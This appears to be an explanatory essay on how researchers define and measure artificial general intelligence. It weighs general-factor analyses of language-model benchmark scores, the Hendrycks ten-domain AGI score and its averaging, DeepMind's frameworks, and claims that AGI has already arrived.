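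The students' 1,461 points cannot be divided into a part from reasoning and a part from sharing. Sharing multiplied the students' scores by eight and the programs' scores by only two, so its value depended on the players' ability to reason. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* mentions a similar observation, that cumulative culture appears only after individuals pass certain thresholds in problem-solving.

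Defenders of the individual mind can also point out that other animals live among people without learning much of what people know. A dog may hear human speech every day of its life and never learn to read, while almost any healthy child can grow up to join a culture of sailors, farmers or programmers that the child did nothing to invent.

Chollet argued in 2017 that children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that the visual cortex also needs light to develop properly, but that this doesn't mean the ability to see is stored in the light. Children have always grown up among other people, so evolution could rely on their company. That is a fair answer, but it means that a person has the general capacity only after the right kind of upbringing.

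He also thinks that machines may need culture less than people do. Human players built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, but DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero overtook them after playing against itself for three days. Go is an easy case, though, because the rules are fixed and a program can find out at once who has won. Nobody could learn how to prepare manioc safely in this way, because they couldn't run millions of trials in an afternoon.

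Human technology is good evidence that people can learn an unusually wide range of things, but not of what one person could achieve alone. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggests that people with computers and people in organisations are closer to general intelligence than individuals on their own. An engineer trying to reproduce the breadth of human achievement has to decide whether to copy a person or a society.

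### Would a different goal be better?

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to replace AGI with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI). An SAI could learn to outperform people at anything they can do, and to do useful tasks that they can't. They would measure an SAI by how quickly it acquires new skills.

Defining artificial general intelligence by what a system can learn allows a system to count as general without having mastered every skill. A student might become a surgeon, a pilot or a violinist, and it would be odd to call the student narrow for not having time to become all three. The definition also avoids treating human performance as a ceiling.

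Learning speed is hard to measure, because a program already trained on a task will seem to learn it instantly. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but his formula divides by prior knowledge and experience to correct for this. The measured speed also depends on which tasks are included. SAI excludes useless tasks by requiring "utility", but Goldfeder and colleagues don't define the term, so their definition still lacks a task distribution.

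The definition of SAI also relies on the range of human abilities, because it requires a system to be able to learn everything in that range. Yet Goldfeder and colleagues call it inconsistent to define general intelligence by that range. Hassabis defines AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that people can, so an SAI that had finished learning those tasks would meet his definition.

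Much of the dispute is therefore about the word "general". Both sides think that people can't do everything and that finite systems have to specialise. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", which is most of what Hassabis and MIRI mean by general intelligence. In the earlier interview, LeCun began to say that people are "only slightly more general than" something else, but the interviewer interrupted him. The Decoder has since reported his view that real intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without prior training, which is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to ask how much a system learns. LeCun and Hassabis also agreed in January 2026 that language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, according to Fortune (2026).

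The two speakers disagree in substance about how far human learning extends, since "slightly more general" and "extremely general" are different estimates even if both use "general" in the same way. Goldfeder and colleagues also make an engineering claim that doesn't depend on terminology. They expect specialised systems to outperform broad ones, and think that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, made great progress by concentrating on one scientific problem. Training a system on several tasks at once can make it worse at each if the tasks compete for the same resources.

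Goldfeder and colleagues add that spreading a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks would leave almost none for each. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but learning to read helps with thousands of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves accept that training on several tasks can help if the tasks share a structure. Whether a specialist outperforms a generalist will therefore depend on how much the tasks overlap.

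The history of game-playing programs gives some support to each side. Deep Blue could play only chess. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a variant of the algorithm behind AlphaGo later broke records in chess and also did very well at Atari video games, so a more general way of learning beat methods built for one game. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that such methods still succeed by exploiting structure shared by a family of tasks. Each trained program was also a specialist that played only one game. The results favour general learning methods, but they leave open whether a single trained system can have many skills without being worse at each of them.

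## Do AI systems have a general factor like the human one?

Scores of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, nearly always correlate positively across benchmarks, as people's scores do across mental tests. If skills competed for resources inside a trained model, models that are better at mathematics should tend to be worse at something else, which would produce negative correlations. Such trade-offs could still exist within a single model, since a larger model may have more resources for every skill.

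To look for a general factor, researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test, much as Spearman did with pupils and school subjects. They then use standard factor analysis to extract factors from the correlations between benchmark scores. A *benchmark factor* is the single factor that summarises how models differ across many benchmarks.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, call the analogy between models and human test-takers mathematical rather than cognitive. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, also points out that published models are not a representative sample, because companies may release only the ones that did well in internal tests.

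### Achievement or intelligence?

As Kearns recounts, the first study of this kind found three correlated factors rather than a single one. Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 AI models in 2023 and named the factors comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but their statistical model fitted the data poorly, as one would expect with such a small sample.

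In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 AI models from a public leaderboard, after removing redundant ones from an initial 3,862. They tried to sort the benchmarks into the broad abilities of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, but could not get an acceptable fit. Their final statistical model had a general factor underlying every benchmark, which explained about 66% of the variance, and a smaller factor for knowledge and literacy. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, they found little evidence of fluid reasoning and thought the general factor was better described as achievement than intelligence.

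*Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) distinguishes intelligence from achievement and expertise. It defines human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" through perception and thought, and artificial intelligence as the same capacity in a system that uses algorithms. A task is novel if the test-taker has never practised it and, ideally, does not know what type of question to expect. Success on familiar tasks is evidence of achievement or expertise. If two students get the same mark in an algebra exam, but only one had practised the questions beforehand, the mark is better evidence of the other student's intelligence.

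Gignac and Szodorai think the usual ways of training and testing AI lead to achievement rather than intelligence. Their concern is reasonable, because benchmark questions sometimes appear in training data, and Kearns cites studies in which changing only the names in arithmetic problems considerably altered models' scores.

But novelty is hard to apply as a strict rule, even to people. Gignac and Szodorai illustrate objective scoring in intelligence tests with a vocabulary question, which tests something people have already learned. They also describe AGI as a reflection of the variance shared by AI systems' performances. This makes AGI a statistic about a population, so a machine with no others to compare it with could not have AGI, however many novel problems it solved.

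### One factor or several?

A smaller but more recent set of models gave an even stronger general factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, including graduate-level science, programming, competition mathematics and following instructions. One factor explained 75% of the variance, compared with the usual 40% to 60% in human tests. The loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. They found only one factor worth keeping under parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than random data would produce.

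Maimon and colleagues, by contrast, found eight factors among 60 models. Their 44 tasks were more varied, including judging the sentiment of film reviews, summarising news and recognising offensive comments. They required the factors to be uncorrelated and rotated them so that each depended mainly on a few tasks. This spreads any variance the tasks share over several factors, much as rotation seemed to remove g from the chimpanzee data, so finding eight factors does not rule out a general one.

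Separate scores can still be useful, because two of the chatbots had almost identical public ratings, 1322 and 1316, but quite different strengths. However, a plain average of the task scores predicted public ratings better (a correlation of 0.86) than an average of the eight skill scores did (0.73).

Kearns analysed the most models, 4,395, on 19 sets of puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The models ranged from less than 1 billion to more than 140 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. One factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and the number of parameters accounted for about 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns concludes that the supposed general ability is a proxy for size. A revised analysis included size and assumed that scores rise with ability in an S-shaped curve. It replaced the dominant factor with three that explained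 41%, 36% and 14%.

Kearns's own results cast doubt on this conclusion. With the S-shaped curve but without size, the three main factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before, so the dominant factor split because of the curve, whether or not the analysis included size. Kearns also allowed the factors to correlate, so there could still be a general factor above them, as g is above the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores on every task, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so size seems to explain only part of the pattern.

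### Did the factor rise and fall?

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI systems grew stronger until early 2024 and then weakened. If it were a fixed property of this kind of system, its strength should stay roughly constant as the systems improve. Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 42% of the possible scores were available, because new models often lacked results on old benchmarks and old models on new ones. He could calculate robust correlations for the 28 pairs formed by eight of the benchmarks. All were positive, with an average of 0.82.

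For his main analysis he used four benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). In some analyses he added GPQA Diamond. His results are easy to confuse, because they come from different sets of models and benchmarks:

| Models compared | Number of models | Number of benchmarks | Variance explained by the first component |
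|---|---|---|---|
| Released February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 4 | 79% |
| Released March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Released April to September 2024 | 7 | 4 | 80% |
| Released from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |
| All with complete scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| The same 19, with the time trend removed | 19 | 5 | 77% |

The figure fell from 92% to 64% within periods on four benchmarks. Krakauer thinks the factor was strongest while every company relied on larger models and more data, and then weakened as companies specialised, for example by building models that work through long chains of reasoning before they answer.

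The 64% comes from only four models, which is too few to draw any conclusion from. With four models, even four unrelated benchmarks would give a first component that explains about 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer cautions that he could not run parallel analysis on this period. In the other analyses where he used it, no second factor passed the test.

Saturated benchmarks could also lower the figure. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to full marks that it no longer separates them. Suppose a model's score on each of two benchmarks is its overall quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. If overall quality has a standard deviation of 10 points across the models, the two benchmarks correlate at 0.92. If all the models are near the top and that standard deviation shrinks to 2 points, the correlation drops to 0.31, even though the models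 still work in the same way.

The drop from 92% to 80% is better supported, because both figures are well above chance. But the earlier period lasted thirteen months and the later one six. Models released over a longer period are likely to differ more in overall quality, which raises the correlations between their scores. Krakauer argues that the passage of time cannot explain the decline because there is almost no time trend within six months, but this applies only to the later period. When he added models one by one in order of release, the first component on four benchmarks stayed above 90% throughout.

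The 77% at the bottom of the table is the 90% above it corrected for release date. For each benchmark, Krakauer estimated the score expected from a model's release date and subtracted it from the actual score. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. The remaining differences still had an average correlation of 0.71 across benchmarks, so the general factor is not just a result of newer models being better at everything.

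Krakauer also looked for trade-offs by subtracting the general component from the scores and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He takes this as evidence that, beneath the general factor, models gain one skill at the expense of another, but the subtraction itself produces most of this result. All five benchmarks contributed about equally to the component, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, and a positive remainder on one benchmark must be offset by negative ones elsewhere. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be about −0.25, so the negative average is not evidence of a trade-off.

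The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. MATH still correlated with GPQA Diamond at 0.59, and GSM8K with HumanEval at 0.53. These correlations may mean that difficult reasoning and routine step-by-step work form separate groups below the general factor, though 19 models is a small sample.

### What could produce a benchmark factor?

A factor summarises differences, so only something that differs between models can produce it. Nearly all LLMs are transformers, a type of neural network, but a design or training text that they all share cannot explain why some score higher than others. Krakauer lists the transformer design as a possible common mechanism behind the factor and shared training data as a rival explanation, but either could contribute only through some difference between models. For example, one company might have collected more and cleaner text than another, covering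 law, chemistry and programming alike.

*Training compute*, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is the most obvious difference. With more compute, a company can train a bigger model on more text, which tends to improve almost all of the model's abilities. A model's size, measured in parameters, is only a rough guide to compute, because a small model can be trained on a lot of text. Size accounted for about 47% of Kearns's general factor but only 25% of Ilić and Gignac's.

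Compute could explain why models differ without explaining how they solve problems. More compute might improve thousands of separate skills, as faster processors did for the hundred computers, or it might improve one process used for many kinds of problem. Either would produce a strong benchmark factor that correlates with compute, but only the shared process would give an individual model a general capacity. A factor that tracks size could therefore still reflect a general ability.

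Release date can create a correlation between unrelated skills. Suppose models from 2023 score about 40 on both translation and chess problems, and models from 2025 score about 80 on both. Within each year, the two scores vary independently, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Pooling equal numbers of models from both years would still produce a correlation of 0.94. Krakauer's correction for release date addresses this problem only roughly, because it assumes steady improvement and ignores differences in size between models released at the same time.

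Developers' choice of targets could have a similar effect. They know which benchmarks their customers and rivals watch, and can train their models to do well on them. A rich company might hire mathematicians, programmers and chemists to write training examples, while a poor one can't afford any of them. The rich company's model will then do better in all three subjects, even if the company worked on each one separately. Psychologists try to prevent such preparation by keeping test questions secret.

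Finally, the general factor may come from a common mechanism. A model might, for instance, use the same process for keeping track of intermediate results when it proves theorems, plans journeys and finds errors in programs. Models in which this process worked better would score higher on all three. A general factor would also appear if different tasks used different combinations of several smaller processes, as in Thomson's theory of human test scores. These explanations are compatible, and the published correlations do not show how much each contributes.

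### Does a similar factor measure the same thing?

Even a very strong benchmark factor might have little to do with human g. Length, width and weight correlate in both dogs and ships, so each population has a general factor of size. But dogs differ in size because of their genes and how they grew, and ships because of what their designers wanted them to carry.

A test has *measurement invariance* across two populations if it measures the same property in the same way in both. A person and a model with the same amount of the property should then have the same expected score. In a simple factor model, the score on test j is

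$$X_j=\tau_j+\lambda_j\eta+\varepsilon_j$$

Here η is the amount of the property, λ is the test's loading, τ is the expected score when η is zero, and ε is error. To compare people with models on the property, λ and τ need to be the same in both populations. Suppose they have these values for a law exam and a test of reading clocks:

| | Expected law score | Expected clock score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20 + 10η | 70 + 5η |
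| Models | 50 + 10η | 10 + 5η |

In both populations, higher law scores go with higher clock-reading scores, and the loadings are identical. But a person who scores 60 in law has a general factor score (η) of 4 and should score 90 on clocks, while a model with the same law score has an η of 1 and should score only 15. Anyone who inferred from the law exam that the model could read clocks as well as a person with the same score would be badly wrong. Analysing the correlations in each population separately would not reveal the problem, because correlations do not depend on the intercepts (τ).

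Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models and a few people adapted versions of three psychological tests, though a formal test of invariance would require many more people and models to take the same tests. In one test, the test-taker searches for tokens hidden in boxes and should avoid reopening boxes they know are empty. The eleven people made mistakes mostly because they forgot which boxes they had opened, and they scored 0.98 out of 1 when they had a record of their earlier moves. The models always had such a record, yet several scored close to zero on the hard version with pictures. A low score therefore suggests that a person has poor memory, but that a model has difficulty using the information available to it.

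People also largely agreed about which versions of the tests were harder. Only two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, matched the human order of difficulty about as well as people matched one another. For the other eight, the correlation with the human order was near zero or negative.

The models' results on Raven's matrices also differ from human results. These abstract pattern puzzles are a standard test of fluid reasoning, which in people is almost identical to g. The models' scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. With ten models, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is only a hint that the factors differ. But the models' combined score on all three psychological tests correlated at 0.86 with the benchmark average. Haznitrama and colleagues' tests may therefore share a general factor with ordinary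 benchmarks and still measure something different in models from what they measure in people.

### What would show a common mechanism?

Krakauer proposes removing the general component and then checking whether the same benchmarks cluster together in different periods. His results were mixed. The remaining correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 in one period to 0.13 in the other, while the correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond only moved from −0.74 to −0.77. Each period had only seven models. Even perfectly stable clusters would be weak evidence of a mechanism, because they might arise from companies using the same kinds of data and pursuing the same targets in each period.

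Comparing models with the same training compute, similar data and similar release dates would be more informative. If one model still did better than another on widely different tasks, compute and release date could not be the reason. The tasks should also be ones that no developer had trained for, such as puzzles written after the models were finished. These controls would rule out several other explanations, but the better model might still have more separate skills rather than a stronger general factor.

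Training experiments could test for a shared process more directly. Researchers could take two copies of a model, train one on a narrow skill such as finding errors in proofs, and give the other the same amount of training on something else. If the proof-trained copy also became better at planning journeys and diagnosing engine faults, and the researchers had checked that its training material contained no help with either, it must have learned something that those tasks use.

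The strongest evidence would come from changing a process inside a model. Kearns suggests using interpretability methods, which study and alter a model's internal workings, to find out what causes its benchmark scores. If disabling one process made a model worse at many different tasks, especially those with high loadings on the benchmark factor, and disabling other processes of similar size did not, this would be good evidence that the tasks depend on that process. But disabling a process for reading questions would have the same effect, so researchers would also need to test the altered model on easy questions with equally demanding wording, to check that it could still process the wording. They would then have to show that the process works better in models with higher factor scores, because a process that works equally well in every model cannot contribute to the factor.

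## Can human ability tests define AGI?

Researchers can compare a machine's abilities with a person's without knowing what goes on inside either. They list what people can do, test the machine on each ability, and see how much of the list it covers. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *A Definition of AGI* because they regard humans as the only existing example of general intelligence. They define AGI as an AI system whose mental abilities match or exceed those of a well-educated adult in versatility (the breadth of its skills) and proficiency (their depth).

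### Ten domains worth ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted their ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, the hierarchy of abilities that psychologists derived from people's test scores. Each domain contributes up to 10 points to an "AGI score", and a system with 100 is an AGI. They scored two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
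|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
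| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and ten of those points came from seeing and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 could not do at all. Both models scored zero for storing memories because neither kept learning after its training ended.

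Hendrycks and colleagues define their battery by kinds of task, with examples, rather than by a fixed set of questions. Anyone can test a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. A tester might check common sense by asking what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, and memory storage by asking for a grocery list from an earlier conversation. To check whether the system invents facts, the tester might ask about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place.

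A company can't train a model on questions that nobody has written yet, so a test that uses new questions is harder to cheat than an ordinary benchmark. But two testers may give the same system different scores, as Hendrycks and colleagues accept. This is awkward for a definition with a cut-off at exactly 100, because the testers could then disagree about whether the system is AGI.

Only the ten domains are weighted equally. Within them, planning is worth 1 point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, while calculus is worth 2 and a natural-sounding voice 3. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and say that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5's score depends heavily on this choice. If knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted double and the other domains counted less to compensate, it would score 74. If memory storage counted triple instead, it would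 score 44.

A score of 100 is also a higher standard than "well-educated" suggests. It requires mastering everything in the battery, including calculus, the shapes of molecules and musical rhythm, and many people with degrees have not done that. So a person could fall short of this definition of general intelligence, even though it is supposed to be modelled on people.

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, with none for newer systems. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Hendrycks's co-author Adam Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. But a model could score 95 with full marks in nine domains and only half marks for storing memories.

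### Why the choice of average matters

Adding up ten equally weighted scores amounts to taking their *arithmetic mean*, so a strength in one domain can make up for a weakness in another. Suppose a system scores 90% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 81%. Its *geometric mean*, the tenth root of the scores' product, is 0% because one of the scores is zero.

Both belong to a family of averages. For n scores s₁ to sₙ,

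$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, letting p approach 0 gives the geometric mean, and setting p to −1 gives the *harmonic mean*. The lower p is, the more a weak domain pulls the result down:

| Nine domains | Tenth domain | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 10% | 82% | 72% | 50% |
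| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a general intelligence needs adequate ability in every essential domain, so strengths should not fully offset weaknesses. His measure takes the average of M over all values of p from −1 to 1. It reduces GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. (The 58% is one point above the published total.)

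GPT-5's zero for memory storage makes its true geometric mean 0%, but Fourati reports 16% because his formula replaces zero with a tiny positive number. Making that number a thousand times larger would double the reported mean, and making it a thousand times smaller would halve it. The combined measure is less sensitive to this choice but penalises a zero in any domain heavily. A system with 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth would score less than 40%.

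Fourati also points out that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a later set of Chollet's puzzles, where two versions of the model solved about 10% and 18%. GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a different reasoning benchmark. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and there is no reason to expect the share of puzzles a model solves to equal an average of its abilities.

### Which average does human intelligence support?

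Fourati takes the positive manifold as evidence that human abilities reinforce one another, so a serious weakness in one should limit the whole. But Thomson produced the same correlations with dice, without any reinforcement. If anything, psychometric practice supports something more like the arithmetic mean, because the first component is a weighted sum in which a good score on one test offsets a bad score on another. Kovacs and Conway do multiply in their model, but only a person's chances of meeting the different demands of a single question.

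Someone with amnesia so severe that they can't form new lasting memories may still be able to follow an argument, do algebra and speak two languages. A geometric mean would give this person a general intelligence of zero, which is absurd. The arithmetic mean would take off only a tenth, which also seems wrong as a summary, because the person might be unable to hold most jobs or live alone.

The right way to average domain scores depends on what the tasks require. If each score is the chance of meeting a task's demands in that domain, independently of the others, then the system with 90% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth succeeds at 81% of tasks that need one randomly chosen domain. It succeeds at about 65% of tasks that need two different randomly chosen domains, and at none that need all ten. A person with amnesia might therefore do well at translating letters and very badly at running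 a year-long building project. Choosing an average amounts to assuming a distribution of tasks, and human intelligence doesn't determine which distribution to use.

The choice of average affects claims about progress, such as Khoja and Hiscott's statement that GPT-5 is roughly halfway to AGI. It doesn't affect whether a system meets Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, since a system with 100% in every domain scores 100% on any average. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a 90% total but no memory storage would have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the ten domain scores as well as the total.

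### Do human domains fit machines?

The CHC model comes from studies of how people differ, and machines may differ in other ways. On the working memory tests, GPT-5 got full marks for text, a quarter of the marks for images and none for sound. On the speed tests, it got full marks for reading, writing and arithmetic and none for the other seven. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models score 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's pattern puzzles when given a description in words instead of the picture. GPT-5's weaknesses seem to follow the format of the material at least as closely as they follow the CHC domains. This fits Ilić and Gignac's failure to sort AI benchmarks into CHC abilities.

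A list of tasks can still be useful even if its headings don't match how a machine works. If the question is whether a system can do what an educated adult can, the system has to handle both pictures and text, whichever heading they come under. The headings matter more when someone uses a domain score to predict performance on untested tasks. A low "reasoning" score could mislead them if the system failed because it misread a picture.

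A machine may also answer a question differently from a person. People who can repeat a long string of digits backwards are probably good at holding information in mind, so psychologists can use the test to predict how well they will cope with other tasks. A language model may simply read the digits again from its input. Nobody has shown that the test has measurement invariance between people and models, so even full marks may not predict how well a model will cope with other tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues address one version of this problem, in which a model has seen the test questions in training, by advising testers to reword questions or use similar new ones.

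Finally, a model built from differences between people will miss whatever they all share. Hendrycks and colleagues filled some of these gaps by adding things almost everyone can do, such as recognising everyday objects. But their battery doesn't test whether a system takes the initiative, persists with a goal or notices that a task is not worth doing. They treat AI that can operate indefinitely by itself and acquire resources as separate from AGI, and it could arrive before or after AGI. That is consistent, but it means a system could score 100 even if it never did anything without being told to.

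A post on the forum LessWrong, *a bad definition of agi*, gives an everyday example of the missing judgement. The writer asked an AI model to restructure some code, and it followed the instructions exactly and made the code more confusing. When the writer asked afterwards whether the change had been a good idea, the model answered no. A competent colleague would probably have objected before starting, but a test made up of separate questions is unlikely to reveal this difference.

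### Workarounds and tools

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term *capability contortions* for strengths that hide a weakness elsewhere. For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread a very long record of its earlier work, and a model that invents facts can look up answers with a search engine. They consider these methods brittle and expensive, and they expect rereading to fail on tasks that depend on context built up over days or weeks.

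The LessWrong post objects that the tests treat search as a workaround but allow *chain of thought*, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This also uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic. The post also imagines an AI made of four parts that are stupid separately but intelligent together, and argues that the tests would wrongly fail it. This argument is weaker, because a tester could test all four parts as one system.

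The first objection is good. People also work out long sums on paper, and nobody thinks this makes their mathematical ability an illusion. If rereading old records fails on long tasks, a test lasting several weeks would show this without banning the method. The ban makes sense only if the aim is to test whether the machine has the same underlying abilities as a person, which is a stricter requirement than matching an adult's versatility and proficiency.

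### A failed attempt to prove incompatibility

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, claims to show by experiment that the CHC model cannot apply to language models at all. He gave models questions on four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, crystallised knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing. He had each answer marked by a program that accepted only an exact match with the expected answer, and by a language model that judged whether the answer contained the right idea. Across 1,800 answers, the two sets of marks correlated at only 0.175.

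Every model scored 100% for exact matches on crystallised knowledge, but the judge gave them only 25% to 62%. Reddy calls this statistically impossible if the measurement were valid, and concludes that applying human tests to these models is a category error.

Faulty marking is a far more likely explanation. In Reddy's own example, a model answers a question about the capital of France with a full sentence about Paris. The exact-match program gives the answer 0 and the judge gives it 1, which is the reverse of the results he reports for knowledge questions. In his summary, he describes the exact-match scores on these questions both as close to zero and as perfect. The judge's instructions, as printed, award 1.0 for both correct and incorrect answers.

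The paper has other errors. Its list of nine models includes Gemini 3 Pro Preview twice, and its results cover eight. Gemini 2.5 Flash received the highest IQ, 121, although Claude Opus 4.1, which received 115, did at least as well on all four abilities under both marking methods. The low overall correlation between the two methods is also misleading, because it includes the knowledge questions, on which the exact-match marks did not vary. For fluid reasoning alone, the correlation was 0.685.

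Even with no mistakes, two ways of marking the same answers could give different results without revealing anything about intelligence. The experiment does illustrate that an answer key written for people may penalise a machine's correct but wordy answers, a practical problem that testers can solve with better marking. Reddy does not cite *A Definition of AGI*, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not seem to have replied to him.

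### DeepMind's levels and faculties

Google DeepMind's 2023 framework, *Levels of AGI*, ranks systems by performance and breadth. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that it compares systems with people who have the relevant skill, much as an employer hires a trained accountant rather than someone picked at random. A "competent AGI" matches the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an "expert AGI" matches the 90th percentile. According to Todd, the paper's 2025 update still put current systems at the lower "emerging" level.

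This standard is very different from matching a well-educated adult. A competent AGI would have to translate as well as a typical translator and keep accounts as well as a typical accountant, and hardly anyone can do both. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately avoided combining many people's skills in this way.

In March 2026 DeepMind published a framework closer to theirs. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions. It adds two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. The list draws on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as on test scores, so it can include abilities that healthy people share. It omits speed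 because speed depends partly on hardware.

Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts, including *A Definition of AGI*, for lacking robust comparisons with people. They propose giving the same unpublished tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They would report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty, without combining the results into a total score.

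They also prefer to test a whole system, including its built-in tools, and to give people the same tools. They admit that this can change what a test measures. For instance, if a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer tests its memory.

They write that a system above the human median in all ten faculties would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but it doesn't mean the system would match half the people in all ten. Suppose people's scores follow bell curves and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5. Only one person in eleven would then be above the median in all ten, and a system just above every median would equal or beat only about one person in eleven in every faculty.

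Burnell and colleagues also say that a system lagging behind humans in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. If lagging means scoring below the human median, most people would fail this standard too, since few people reach the median in every faculty.

Burnell and colleagues found few good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, to help fill these gaps.

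### What a capability profile can establish

A *capability profile* is a list of separate ability scores for one system. A good profile could show, for example, that a system with no internet access did better than 80% of a stated sample of adults on new attention tasks, and better than 20% on new learning tasks. Other researchers could check every part of that claim. Because AI systems can give very different answers to the same question, the researchers would need to run each task several times and report how uncertain the scores are.

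A profile of test scores is better evidence against a claim of general intelligence than for one. GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage is enough to refute a claim that it had the full range of an educated adult's abilities without outside tools. High scores in all ten domains would show breadth on the tasks tested but would not prove that the system had a general capacity in Shevlin and colleagues' sense, because ten unrelated programs, with a switch to select between them, could earn the same scores.

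Profiles can also help developers find the cause of a failure. If an assistant keeps losing track of a long project, low scores for planning and memory would suggest where to look. But Burnell and colleagues say researchers still have to find out how each faculty relates to performance in real work. They recommend testing a system on the actual job before using it. A hospital that wants help with discharge letters, for example, should test the system on discharge letters, whatever the system's profile.

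## Why do researchers disagree about whether AGI has arrived?

A capability profile doesn't give a yes or no answer to whether a system is an AGI, but some researchers think AGI already exists. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in Noema in 2023, took this view and compared the leading language models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but that people could already program for many kinds of calculation. On this view, later models would be better, but the early ones were already general.

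Chen, Belkin and their two colleagues in San Diego made a fuller case in *Nature* in February 2026. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, they argued that current language models are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards".

### The case that AGI is here

Chen and colleagues informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a summary of their article on the philosophy site Daily Nous, quotes their view that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They still think that people clearly have general intelligence and that a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, despite being superhuman at arithmetic. We conclude that other people have general intelligence from their conversation and behaviour, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want to judge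 machines in the same way.

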